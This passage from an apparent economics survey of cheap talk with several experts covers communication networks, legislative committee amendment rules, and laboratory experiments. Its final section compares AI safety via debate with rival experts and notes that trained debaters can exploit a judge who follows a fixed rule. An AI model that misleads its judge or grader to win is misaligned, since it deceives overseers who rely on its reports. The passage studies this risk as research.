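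How the messages are distributed also matters. If the biases are only 0.03 apart, there is an equilibrium in which the other four all tell C the truth and nobody else learns anything. In another, C tells A, B and D, and there are no other honest messages. The total loss from uncertainty is 0.246 with the four messages and 0.236 with the three, because a first message improves a decision more than a fourth one does. (Neither is the best equilibrium available.)

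It is harder for outsiders to be honest with members of a large group. Suppose a group of eight and a group of two have biases 0.06 apart, and everyone is honest within their own group. A member of the large group already hears from seven colleagues, so nobody in the small group can be honest with them. A member of the small group hears from only one colleague, so four members of the large group can also be honest with them.

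Speaking publicly can make people more honest. With two groups of five and the same gap of 0.06, private messages let each person get honest reports from their four colleagues and one outsider. If every message has to go to everyone, all ten people can be honest. A speaker who exaggerated to influence the other group would also mislead their own colleagues, whose decisions they don't want to distort. If the gap is large enough, this restraint is too weak and private messages are better, because people can at least be honest within their own group. Galeotti and colleagues show that sending each message to the speaker's whole group and some members of the other can work better than either.

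In *Strategic Communication Networks*, Hagenbach and Koessler (2009) derive a similar restraint from people's wish to coordinate. In their model, people want their decisions to suit the state and to be close to each other's. A speaker's honesty depends on who else the speaker informs, but not on who else informs the listener, because crowding doesn't arise. The speaker will tell a group of listeners the truth only if the speaker's bias is close enough to the average bias of every subset of the group, since the speaker could lie to any subset.

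In one example, four people have biases of −4.1, 0, 3.8 and 4.1. The person with a bias of 0 can be honest with the other three together, but not with any one or two of them alone. Lying to all three would be unattractive because their biases largely cancel out, and lying to only some of them would make their decisions clash with those of the people who heard the truth.

In this model, anyone left out of a conversation is worse off than if it hadn't happened, because the others respond to information that the excluded person doesn't have. Total welfare still rises whenever more people hear the truth.

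People in both models speak only once, so nobody can pass on what they have heard. In *Dynamics of strategic information transmission in social networks*, Foerster (2019) lets neighbors in a network talk repeatedly and gives a sufficient condition for a fully informative equilibrium.

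## Legislative committees and the choice of amendment rule

Most legislators know little about most of the bills they vote on. They refer each bill to a committee whose members know more about the subject and usually have aims of their own. According to the informational theory of legislatures, chambers keep committees mainly to get this knowledge, and choose procedures that encourage committee members to gather and share it.

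*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) begins with a puzzle about the US House of Representatives. In the late nineteenth century, the House increasingly voted on committee bills without allowing amendments. From 1868, for example, it could bring a bill to the floor and pass it with a single motion that needed a two-thirds vote. Since the House sets its own rules, it isn't obvious why a majority would give up the power to change a bill.

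They argue that a committee has little reason to study a subject if the chamber will rewrite whatever it proposes. Under the open rule, the chamber can replace the committee's bill with any other policy, so the bill is only cheap talk. Under the closed rule, the chamber must either accept the bill as written or keep existing policy. The committee then gets more of what it wants, so it has more reason to learn about the subject and to put what it learns into the bill.

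If the status quo is so bad that the chamber would accept almost any bill, the closed rule amounts to delegation, which is better than consultation when there is a single expert whose bias is small enough. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that the chamber gains by restricting its own power to amend unless the committee's preferences are very different from its own or expertise costs too much. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that a closed rule is also the best procedure with one committee if the chamber can commit in advance to rejecting each proposal with a certain probability.

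### Informed members on both sides

Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the theory in 1989 to heterogeneous committees, whose informed members disagree with the chamber in opposite directions. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) restates the model in the terms of the running example. The decision-maker is the chamber's median voter, whose ideal policy is θ. The two members have biases of b and −b, where b is at most 1/4. Both know θ and send their messages simultaneously. Under the closed rule, the upward-biased member writes the bill and the other makes a speech. The status quo is 1/2.

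Under the open rule, the chamber follows the members' reports if they match. If they conflict, it treats them as uninformative and chooses 1/2, as it would without any advice.

Suppose the bias b is 0.1. In state 0.8, the downward-biased member wants 0.7, so they prefer the honest outcome of 0.8 to the 0.5 that would result from contradicting their colleague. But in state 0.6, this member wants 0.5 and can get it by contradicting their colleague. The threat of 0.5 therefore keeps both members honest only in states at least 0.2 from the middle. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the members send random messages and the chamber chooses 0.5.

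Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed-rule equilibrium gives the member who writes the bill much more influence. With b still at 0.1, the outcome depends on the state as follows:

- Below 0.4, the proposer gets their ideal policy. In state 0.2 they propose 0.3, which the other member prefers to the status quo despite wanting 0.1.
- Between 0.4 and 0.6, the chamber keeps the status quo.
- Between 0.6 and 0.8, the other member would rather keep the status quo than accept the proposer's ideal. The proposer therefore writes a compromise bill that leaves this member indifferent. In state 0.7, for example, the proposer wants 0.8 but proposes 0.7.
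- Above 0.8, the status quo is so low that the other member again prefers the proposer's ideal, and the chamber adopts it.

### Information against influence

The chamber's expected payoff (minus its expected loss) is −16b³/3 under the open rule and −16b³/3 − b²(1 − 8b) under the closed rule. The last term is negative when the bias b is below 1/8 and positive when it is above, so the chamber does better under the open rule unless the bias is large.

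To explain the reversal, Gilligan and Krehbiel split the loss into two parts. Let X be the action minus the state. The expected loss is then

E[X²] = Var(X) + (E[X])².

The variance is the informational loss. It arises because policy fails to track the state, and it hurts all three players. The squared average is the distributional loss, which arises because policy favors the proposer on average. The distributional loss is zero under the open rule because the chamber can correct any such average tilt.

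At b = 0.1, the chamber's loss under the open rule is 0.0053, all of it informational. The closed rule reduces the informational loss to 0.0037 but adds a distributional loss of 0.0036, for a total of 0.0073, so the chamber is better off under the open rule.

At b = 0.2, the open rule pools every state between 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss rises to 0.0427. That is slightly worse than delegating the decision to either member, which would cost 0.04. The closed rule leaves an informational loss of 0.0171 and a distributional loss of only 0.0016, for a total of 0.0187. The distributional loss falls because the proposer now gets their ideal in fewer states. (The closed-rule formula counts compromise bills in states up to 1/2 + 3b, which is above 1 when b exceeds 1/6. Leaving out the impossible states raises the total at b = 0.2 to 0.0203, but the closed rule is still better.)

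At both biases, the chamber would lose more by consulting only one member under the open rule, so adding a second member with the opposite bias helps under either rule.

### What the chamber believes after a contradiction

Krishna and Morgan challenged the case for the closed rule in their 2001 paper on legislative procedure. They constructed an open-rule equilibrium with full revelation for every b up to 1/4, the general limit for equal and opposing biases on a line. Their best closed-rule equilibrium gives the chamber −4b³/3, which is better than Gilligan and Krehbiel's but still short of zero. The chamber's expected losses in the two papers are:

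| Equilibria | Bias | Open rule | Closed rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1989 paper | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0073 |
| 1989 paper | 0.2 | 0.0427 | 0.0187 |
| 2001 paper | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 2001 paper | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0107 |

Under the open rule, the players, preferences and information are the same in both papers. Only the chamber's belief after contradictory reports is different.

Suppose b is 0.1, the upward-biased member reports 0.60 and the other reports 0.55. Gilligan and Krehbiel's chamber learns nothing from the conflicting reports and chooses 0.5. If the state is 0.60, that is the downward-biased member's ideal policy. Krishna and Morgan instead let the policy chosen after a conflict depend on the two reports, as in the general construction for opposing biases, so that it always deters both members from misreporting.

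Under the closed rule, the chamber in both papers keeps the status quo when the members disagree, but the papers define agreement differently. Gilligan and Krehbiel treat the members as agreeing when the bill is b higher than the policy named in the speech, so the proposer can build their bias into the bill. Krishna and Morgan require the two messages to match exactly.

In state 0.2, for example, the proposer can pass a bill of 0.3 in Gilligan and Krehbiel's chamber but not in Krishna and Morgan's. Krishna and Morgan's stricter convention also requires the chamber to hold an implausible belief. To prefer the status quo of 0.5 to a bill of 0.3, the chamber must expect the state to be above 0.4, even though the bill indicates a state of 0.3 and the speech indicates 0.2.

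Full revelation is impossible under the closed rule, whatever the chamber believes. Suppose b is 0.1 and the state is 0.45. The proposer wants 0.55, so they prefer the status quo of 0.5 to the chamber's ideal of 0.45. They can guarantee 0.5 by proposing it, because the chamber then has no other option.

Krishna and Morgan found that the modified rule, a less restrictive procedure, also allows full efficiency. Under this rule, both committee members write bills, and the chamber chooses among the two bills and the status quo. For homogeneous committees, however, they agree with Gilligan and Krehbiel's earlier conclusion. No rule achieves full efficiency with such a committee, but the committee conveys more information under the closed rule than under the open rule, and this gain outweighs the distributional loss however far apart the preferences of the committee and chamber are.

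### Krehbiel's reply

Krehbiel responded in 2001 in a short note printed right after Krishna and Morgan's article. He conceded that the idea of signaling is somewhat vague in all these games, but found it distinctly less plausible in Krishna and Morgan's fully revealing equilibrium than in the earlier equilibria.

The random messages in the 1989 open-rule equilibrium partly explain why the chamber's response to conflicting reports is easier to believe there than in the fully revealing equilibrium. If members draw those messages from the whole range, conflicts are common and come from the middle states. A chamber that hears conflicting reports can then use Bayes' rule to conclude that the state is probably near the middle, so its best choice is 0.5. Rare errors by the members would barely change this conclusion. Bayes' rule does not provide a similar basis for the punishments in the fully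 revealing equilibrium.

Krehbiel also objected that research on the House had found restrictive rules to be more common when committees were heterogeneous. This finding fits the 1989 theory, in which the closed rule helps a chamber learn from opposing members. It doesn't fit Krishna and Morgan's analysis, in which a chamber can learn everything from a heterogeneous committee under the open rule and has more use for the closed rule when the committee is homogeneous.

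That correlation is evidence that the efficient equilibrium doesn't describe Congress, but it doesn't refute the proof that such an equilibrium exists. It supports the informational theory only indirectly, because a divided committee may make a fight on the floor more likely, and party leaders want to prevent one. Battaglini and colleagues consider the field evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers can't observe what legislators privately know. Their own laboratory test, however, favored the 1989 equilibria.

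### Parties, favors and evidence from the House

The main alternatives to the informational theory don't rely on members' knowledge to explain committees. In the distributive theory, legislators trade favors, and committee seats help them keep their promises. A member from a farming district might get influence over farm policy and support a colleague's priorities in return. In the party theory, leaders use committee seats to reward loyalty and control the agenda. Another theory emphasizes rivalry between the two chambers of Congress. In this theory, committees add hurdles that make it harder for outside interests to buy a bill's passage.

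Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* disputes the view that Congress exists mainly to facilitate trades between legislators. One test of the theories is whether committee members have unusually extreme preferences. The distributive theory gives members with a strong interest in a subject a reason to seek seats on its committee, but in the informational theory extreme members make poor advisers. Poole and Rosenthal found that most committees in most Congresses were not preference outliers, which favors the informational theory on this point. In 2001, Groseclose and King compared all four theories with a longer list of facts about Congress and concluded that none could explain the whole list.

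The growth of restrictive procedures is harder to attribute to one motive. A special rule is a resolution from the House Rules Committee that sets the terms for considering a bill. The share of special rules that limited amendments rose from 15.7% in 1975–76 to 44.6% in 1985–86. In *Procedural Choice and the House Committee on Rules*, Dion and Huber study rules from 1975 to 1984 and argue that restrictive rules help secure policies away from the center of the chamber. They find that the Rules Committee's preferences help explain when the House uses such rules. This is a problem for a theory in which the median voter chooses the procedure.

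The dispute continues. In *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design*, Howard and Provins (2026) contrast Krehbiel's emphasis on the median voter with accounts in which the majority party gains an advantage through committee gatekeeping or control of the floor calendar. They ask how far each party's effectiveness depends on the chamber's rules.

*Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) presents a later version of the informational theory that makes the choice of committee part of the design. A lobbyist knows the state and speaks to a committee, which then proposes a bill. With the same uniform state and squared losses, the closed rule is best for the chamber when the lobbyist's bias is at most about 0.32. The committee should share the lobbyist's bias if that bias is at most 1/6, and should have a bias between the lobbyist's and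 the chamber's if it is larger.

For lobbyist biases above that level and up to 1/2, the chamber should use the open rule and a committee biased slightly in the opposite direction from the lobbyist. If the lobbyist's bias is 0.4, the best committee bias is about −0.07. The lobbyist would reveal nothing when speaking directly to the chamber, but some information reaches the chamber through this committee in an equilibrium with randomized messages.

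*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) tests these predictions on 541 House bills from 2001 to 2011. It treats the bill's sponsor as the informed party and measures bias as the distance between the sponsor's voting record and the majority leader's on a scale from −1 to 1. It counts a rule as closed even if the rule allowed a few amendments.

The estimated chance of a closed rule fell from more than 90% to 60% as the sponsor's distance from the majority leader rose from zero to 0.45. The direction matches the theory, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the committee and the Congress. They argue that these controls remove much of the relevant variation, because a committee tends to receive bills from similar sponsors during a Congress.

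Among the bills studied that fell under several committees' jurisdictions, the committee whose chair was closest to the sponsor took the lead about three-quarters of the time, as the theory predicts for moderate biases.

Neither result tests what happens when informed members are biased in opposite directions. Using the majority leader to represent the chamber also makes it hard to separate the informational theory from the party theory. A sponsor who votes like the majority leader may be a trustworthy source of information, but party leaders would also want to protect that sponsor's bill from amendments.

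## What people do in laboratory tests

Experimenters, unlike researchers who study Congress, know exactly what each adviser knows. They choose the state and the biases, and pay each participant more the closer the decision is to that participant's ideal. They can then see which of the game's equilibria, if any, people reach.

### Opposing experts on a line

Battaglini and colleagues tested the 1989 and 2001 theories of legislative committees on 320 students in Hong Kong. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and two experts had opposing biases of 10 or 20, which correspond to 0.1 and 0.2 in the running example. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds, with new partners each round. Some groups used the open rule and others the closed rule, with a status quo of 50. A third set of groups had only one expert and used the open rule.

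Under the open rule, the action rose by 0.851 points for each one-point rise in the state at a bias of 10, and by 0.598 at a bias of 20. It would have risen by one point at both biases if the experts had revealed everything. Decision-makers also chose 50 too often. At a bias of 20, 10.7% of actions were within half a point of 50, compared with 0.5% of states. Both patterns resemble the 1989 equilibrium, in which the chamber chooses the middle when reports conflict, rather than the fully revealing equilibrium of 2001.

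The table gives the decision-maker's losses on the 0-to-1 scale. The predicted losses are from the most informative equilibrium when there is one expert and from the 1989 equilibria when there are two.

| Advice | Bias | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert, open rule | 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0134 |
| One expert, open rule | 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0383 |
| Two experts, open rule | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0094 |
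| Two experts, open rule | 0.2 | 0.0427 | 0.0307 |
| Two experts, closed rule | 0.1 | 0.0073 | 0.0131 |
| Two experts, closed rule | 0.2 | 0.0187 | 0.0368 |

Under the open rule, the loss was lower with two experts than with one, by 30% at the smaller bias and 20% at the larger bias. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each treatment had only four independent groups of students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

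A second expert also had less to add than theory suggests, because single experts did so well. At a bias of 0.1, the loss with one expert was less than half the loss in the best equilibrium. Earlier experiments with one expert had also found what economists call overcommunication, in which experts tell the truth more often, and decision-makers trust them more, than in equilibrium.

### The confusion effect

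Battaglini and colleagues offer another reason why the second expert helped so little. When two reports conflict, some decision-makers seem to ignore both and choose 50, as they would without any advice. They call this the confusion effect. Decision-makers with two experts chose actions close to 50 more often than those with one, although the difference was statistically significant only at the larger bias.

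The experts' behavior may explain some of these choices. In more than 95% of rounds, the upward-biased expert reported a number above the state and the downward-biased expert reported one below it. If each had named their ideal action, the reports would usually have been 20 points apart at the smaller bias and 40 at the larger one. The average gaps were 48 and 75 points.

At a bias of 20, many experts reported an endpoint of the line. Some upward-biased experts reported 100 when the state was only a little above 20, and some downward-biased experts reported 0 when it was almost 70. A decision-maker who averages reports of 0 and 100 also chooses 50. Actions generally followed the average of the two reports, so it is hard to tell how many choices of 50 came from confusion and how many from averaging.

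Experts gain by exaggerating when their reports are averaged, so each responds to the other's exaggeration with more of their own until one of them gives the most extreme report possible.

### Open and closed rules in the laboratory

Under the closed rule, the member who wrote the bill proposed almost exactly their own ideal policy in 70% of rounds with the smaller bias and 53% with the larger one. Chambers accepted nearly all bills below the status quo. They rejected more than half of the bills that exceeded it by up to twice the bias, a range where the two members can't agree according to the 1989 theory.

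Policy favored the proposer, as that theory predicts. The distributional loss was about 0.004 at both biases under the closed rule and less than 0.001 under the open rule.

The theory also predicts that the closed rule brings out more information, enough at a bias of 0.2 to outweigh the distributional loss. In the experiment, informational losses did not differ significantly between the two rules, and at a bias of 0.2 the loss was slightly higher under the closed rule. The chamber's total loss was lower under the open rule at both biases, though the difference was only borderline significant at 0.1 and not significant at 0.2. The results therefore fit the 1989 equilibria better than the fully revealing one, but they don't support the 1989 argument for restricting amendments.

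Battaglini and colleagues ran further versions with 233 more students. In some, partners stayed together for the whole session. In others, the member who made the speech under the closed rule could name a range instead of a single number. None of the main findings reversed. But when the speaker could name a range and the bias was 0.1, the loss under the closed rule fell to 0.0075, significantly below the 0.0134 with one expert, so a second expert can help in some formats.

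### Exaggeration over time

In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran experiments in which two experts reported simultaneously on a single dimension and each privately knew their own bias. The equilibrium predictions fit the results poorly. Experts consistently exaggerated, and exaggerated more as the session went on, until communication began to break down. A naive habit of exaggerating fit this pattern better than reasoning a few steps ahead or learning from earlier rounds, which explained only part of it.

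Decision-makers again averaged the reports, according to Battaglini and colleagues. Averaging works fairly well as long as the two exaggerations roughly cancel out. That may be why *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) describes the outcome of the same experiment as close to full revelation.

The wording of the instructions can also affect how much experts exaggerate. In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) gave participants the same instructions in either political or abstract language. In early rounds, biases led to more exaggeration among those who read the political version.

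### Two issues and four possible states

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea of asking each expert about the matters on which the expert's interests match the decision maker's. This is the later version of their paper about the investor with two advisers. The state was either left or right and either up or down, which gave four equally likely possibilities. In Taiwan, 492 students each played one of eight versions of the game for 50 rounds.

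The payoffs gave the first expert a reason to be honest about left or right, and the second a reason to be honest about up or down. In equilibrium, the decision-maker follows each expert on that expert's issue and so learns the state.

In the basic version, each expert had one state in which honesty was risky. For example, when the state was left and down, the first expert most wanted the decision-maker to choose right and up, which is wrong on both issues. This expert would do best by truthfully saying "left" only if the second expert was at least 69% likely to truthfully say "down".

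Over the last 30 rounds, decision-makers in this version identified the state 48% of the time with two experts and 39% of the time with one. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Lai and colleagues also tried payoffs that removed the risky states, so that each expert wanted the decision-maker to be right about that expert's issue whatever the other expert did. The success rate was 73% with two experts and 45% with one. The improvement from having a second expert was statistically significant in both cases.

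In the basic version, the problem was conflicting reports. When the state was left and down, the first expert recommended right and up 47% of the time and told the truth only 26% of the time. If the second expert recommended left and down, the decision-maker was supposed to combine "right" from the first with "down" from the second, which would have given the first expert no points. Decision-makers did this 52% of the time, but 33% of the time they chose right and up, which gave the first expert 60 points, compared with 20 for an honest outcome. On average, this expert earned 21.2 points by recommending right and up and 21.3 by being honest, and so had almost no reason to be honest.

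When the first expert could say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down", the success rate rose from 48% to 84%. In theory, this restriction should make no difference, because the decision-maker can ignore whatever an expert says about the other issue, but it removed the conflicting reports. Decision-makers followed the advice at least 91% of the time, and experts were honest 79% to 89% of the time even in the risky states. The effect of this restriction is probably the most useful result in these experiments for someone choosing how to consult two experts.

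### A punishment that people don't use

Lai and colleagues then removed the state "right and down", leaving three of the four states, and kept the restriction on what each expert could say. If the first expert said "right" and the second said "down", the decision-maker now knew that at least one of them had lied.

Full revelation was still an equilibrium, but only if the decision-maker responded to this pair of reports by choosing left and up at least 80% of the time. That means acting on the belief that both experts had lied, and Battaglini's test for robust equilibria rules out beliefs of this kind.

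Decision-makers chose left and up only 21% of the time, right and up 43% of the time, and left and down 34% of the time. Each of the last two actions rewards one of the two possible liars. When asked at the end of the session what the state would be after such reports, no decision-maker said left and up.

When the state was left and down, the first expert said "left" 89% of the time in the four-state version but only 40% of the time in the three-state one. The second expert's rate of truthful reports in the other risky state fell from 79% to 41%, though the drop was not statistically significant because one session differed greatly from the other three.

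The share of rounds in which both reports and the action matched the state fell from 84% to 50%. The share in which the action was right, regardless of the reports, fell from 84% to 67%, but this measure overstates how well the three-state version worked because guessing is easier with fewer states.

### The same problem turned on its side

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, gave 249 students in New York a much harder task. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles, measured in whole degrees, so there were 129,600 possible states. Because a circle has no ends, no pair of reports could imply an impossible state, and the decision-maker never needed to punish the experts for sending such a pair.

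In the simplest treatment, each expert had a bias of 60 degrees on one circle and none on the other. The decision-maker could learn everything by following each expert on the circle where that expert was unbiased. The other treatments rotated the biases so that both experts were biased on both circles. In the fully rotated version, the biases were (−45, 45) and (45, 45), which in theory is the same problem in different coordinates.

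Vespa and Wilson measured success on a scale where random choices average 0% and always finding the state scores 100%. In the last five rounds, the scores were 77% in the simplest treatment, 56% with partly rotated biases and 39% with fully rotated ones. Decision-makers found the exact state in 58 of 240 choices in the simplest treatment and in one of 665 in the other two.

Experts behaved similarly in all three treatments. They usually exaggerated in the direction of their bias, by about the size of the bias on average. Decision-makers could have used this pattern. Suppose the state is (100, 100) in the fully rotated version. The first expert exaggerates by their bias and reports (55, 145), and the second exaggerates by twice their bias and reports (190, 190). The average on the first circle is 122.5, which is too high because the second expert exaggerated more. The decision-maker can see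 this on the second circle, where both experts lean the same way and the second expert's report is 45 degrees higher. Subtracting half of this gap from the average on the first circle gives the correct value, 100.

Decision-makers didn't make this kind of correction. Their choices on one circle showed no detectable response to the gap on the other. They used separate rules of thumb for each circle:

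- If the experts had opposing biases, most decision-makers took a weighted average of the reports and gave more weight to the less biased expert.
- If the biases pointed the same way, 51% of decision-makers in the partly rotated version and 62% in the fully rotated one started from the lower report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. Most of the rest took an average.

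The second rule is closely related to the lower-report rule for like biases on a line. If both experts always add 45 and the decision-maker subtracts 45 from the lower report, neither expert can gain by reporting anything else. The experts' exaggerations varied too much for the rule to work well, but many decision-makers took the right general approach.

The failure to connect the two circles, which Vespa and Wilson emphasize, explains only part of the poor results. Given what the experts said, the best response would have scored 81% with partly rotated biases and 72% with fully rotated ones. The best rules of thumb that treat the circles separately would have scored 75% and 59%, far above the actual 56% and 39%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from using simple rules badly. The circles themselves may also have contributed. In 28% of the fully rotated data, decision-makers chose a point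 on the wrong side of the circle, a mistake that couldn't happen on a line.

Relabelling did less harm in the four-state game. Lai and colleagues ran a version in which the first expert had to reveal which diagonal the state was on instead of whether it was left or right. When experts could say only what they were supposed to reveal, the success rate was 84% with either labelling. With unrestricted reports, it was 46% with the diagonals and 48% without them, although the gap widened to 46% against 58% in the last ten rounds. People can evidently combine advice in an unfamiliar way when they only have to cross out possibilities, but not when they have to do arithmetic across two issues.

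### When lies cost money

Albertazzi and colleagues studied 192 students in an online experiment run from Trento in 2021. The state was a whole number between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One expert gained 800 points whenever the guess was "positive", and the other whenever it was "negative". Experts lost about 8 points for every unit by which their report differed from the truth, so this was not strictly cheap talk.

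In theory, even one expert can reveal everything in this experiment. A lie of 96 units costs the expert as much as the expert could gain from it, so the decision-maker can safely believe a positive report of at least 96. In practice, decision-makers guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one expert and 74.0% with two. The amount spent on lies rose from 86 to 182 points per round, so the three participants earned less in total with two experts.

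Although the overall difference was small, accuracy varied widely between rounds. Decision-makers were right 95% of the time when the two experts agreed about whether the number was positive or negative, but only 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, when the experts disagreed. Albertazzi and colleagues had also planned to have the experts report in turn, as Vaccari recommends based on a theory of costly lying, but they didn't have the money to run that treatment.

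Their review of other experiments doesn't suggest that changing the order of speaking solves the problem. In Minozzi and Woon's 2019 experiment, experts spoke in turn and a second opinion didn't help. Bayindir and colleagues (2020) found no significant overcommunication with two experts, whether they spoke simultaneously or in turn.

Competition between experts has worked better when they could stay silent but not lie. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Sheth in which competition made experts disclose significantly more and left decision-makers better off, though experts still withheld some information.

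### Which equilibria people reach

People came closest to full revelation when the decision-maker could follow each expert on a single issue and never had to punish anyone. This happened with 129,600 possible states as well as with four, so the small number of states in Taiwan doesn't by itself explain the success there. But in both experiments, each expert could be trusted on one of the two issues shown on the screen. Battaglini's theory also covers cases where the decision-maker has to find a new way to divide up the question, which the students in New York failed to do.

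No experiment found decision-makers using the punishments that support full revelation when two experts have opposing biases on a one-dimensional issue. When reports conflicted, people mostly chose something between them, believed one of them, or did what they would have done without advice. Battaglini's robustness test, in which the decision-maker believes that one of the two experts is probably right, therefore seems a reasonable guide to which fully revealing equilibria people might reach.

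Experts could often have gained by exaggerating more, so much of the behavior was not an equilibrium. Most sessions may have been too short to show how behavior would eventually change. The students in New York spent only ten rounds as experts. More practice could make advice worse, as in Minozzi and Woon's 2016 experiment, or better, as in the basic version in Taiwan, where the success rate was ten percentage points higher in the last ten rounds than in the last 30 as a whole. Extra practice as a decision-maker made little difference in New York, where some students played that role for 15 final rounds instead of five.

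The participants were also students who advised strangers for small sums, usually with new partners in every round. A professional adviser has a reputation to protect, and a minister may have years to learn how much a department exaggerates. Keeping the same partners for 30 rounds didn't change the main findings in Hong Kong, but 30 rounds in a laboratory only weakly approximate a career of giving advice.

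Participants in most of these games could send only numbers or fixed labels. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2024) suspect that this restriction itself encourages exaggeration. A participant who can only pick a number cannot explain, qualify or question a claim. Real advisers can give reasons, and a decision-maker who hears conflicting advice can ask each adviser what is wrong with the other's advice.

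## Debate between AI systems compared with advice from rival experts

A person who grades an AI system's work can be in the same position as the decision-maker in a cheap-talk game. The system may know whether its answer is right, but the grader can't tell, and the system gains from a good grade either way. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second system debate the first. Both see the question and each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

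After training, the systems don't have to debate in front of the user. Ideally, they have learned to give the right answer first because any other answer would lose the debate. This depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

Debate differs from cheap talk between rival experts on four points:

| | Rival experts | AI debaters |
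|---|---|---|
| What the speakers want | An action near their own ideal, which changes with the state | To win, whatever the truth |
| Whether the listener can check claims | No | Some of them |
| Whether speakers can answer each other | Only if they speak in turn | Usually |
| How the listener responds | However seems best after hearing the messages | By a rule fixed in advance |

### Why the judge must be able to check something

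Suppose Alice and Bob have seen a coin that the judge will never see. Alice wins if the judge says heads, and Bob wins if the judge says tails. Alice can make the same arguments whether the coin shows heads or tails, and so can Bob, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. A player's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so Alice wins equally often whichever way the coin landed. Extra rounds and cleverer judging rules don't change this. Irving and colleagues likewise say that a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody can reveal the coin.

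A debater wants to win whatever the truth is, so the judge needs some facts to check. In Krishna and Morgan's model, two opposing extremists reveal nothing for a similar reason. Moderate experts can reveal more because the action they want depends on the state.

A judge can sometimes settle a debate with a single check, as in an example from Irving and colleagues about counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test every number up to 1,000. Alice says there are 170 primes in that range, when there are 168. She then has to say how many are in each half. Her two counts must add up to 170, so at least one differs from the true counts of 95 and 73. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half again. After about ten steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice had been honest throughout,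 Bob would have had no wrong count to point to.

Irving and colleagues prove that if debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The judge in the theorem is an algorithm, and they say that applying the result to human judges is only an analogy.

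The fixed judging rule also gives debaters a reason to start with their best answer. In another example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The judge may like Hawaii, but letting Alice win would weaken her reason to start with her best answer. The judge can still go to Hawaii, because the verdict and the vacation are separate decisions. In a cheap-talk game, the decision-maker can reward or punish an expert only through the choice of action.

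But debaters can exploit a judge who follows a fixed rule. In equilibrium, a decision-maker knows how the experts slant their reports and allows for it. A judge who never adjusts will keep being misled by the same arguments, and training rewards debaters for finding them.

### Rivals who have evidence

Economists have studied checkable claims since the 1980s. Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality or stay silent, but can't fake the proof. If the buyer takes silence to mean the worst possible quality, any seller with a better product will prove its quality, so the buyer learns the quality from a single seller. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows what they want.

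A more trusting buyer, who takes silence to mean average quality, will never be told when a product is below average. A second seller of the same product wouldn't help, because both would gain from staying silent, but someone who loses from the sale would speak up. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the 1986 result, full revelation follows if, in every state, at least one party wants that state known.

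Sanesi and Vaccari point out that when two opposing sources make fully verifiable reports and there are only two actions to choose from, the decision-maker chooses correctly in every equilibrium. This is a stronger result than most for cheap talk, where there is always also an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores both sources.

Debate is meant to satisfy the same condition, since the debater with the right answer gains from proving it. But finding the proof takes effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to assign this work to opposing parties.

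Suppose there may be evidence for option A, and separately for option B. Searching for either takes effort and succeeds half the time. The decision-maker picks an option if the evidence favors only that one, and otherwise keeps the status quo. An investigator who gets a bonus for any change earns it half the time by searching only for evidence for A. Searching for both earns it no more often, because finding evidence for both options leaves the status quo in place. When each search succeeds exactly half the time, no payment that depends only on the decision makes the second search worthwhile.

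Two advocates solve this problem if each gets a bonus only when their own option wins. For example, if each wins a quarter of the time when both search, a bonus of more than four times the cost of searching is enough to motivate both to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, finds that partisan agents also cost less to hire than impartial ones.

### When lies are possible but costly

In practice, speakers can often distort the truth, but at some risk. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposing speakers who report simultaneously and lose more by telling larger lies. Fully revealing equilibria exist, but they require the listener's beliefs to jump implausibly when a report changes slightly. In the equilibria Vaccari finds plausible, each speaker sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, except in extreme states, where both are always honest.

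In the earlier yes-or-no example, yes is right when the state is positive. A speaker gains 1 from winning and loses the distance between their report and the truth. Suppose the two speakers now report simultaneously and are equally matched, so the decision-maker follows the more extreme report. If the state is 0.6, overturning an honest report would take a lie more than 1.2 from the truth, so the speaker would lose more than they gained. If the state is 0.3, a lie slightly more than 0.6 from the truth is enough. The speaker who wants no is then tempted to lie, and the one who wants yes sometimes exaggerates to prevent it.

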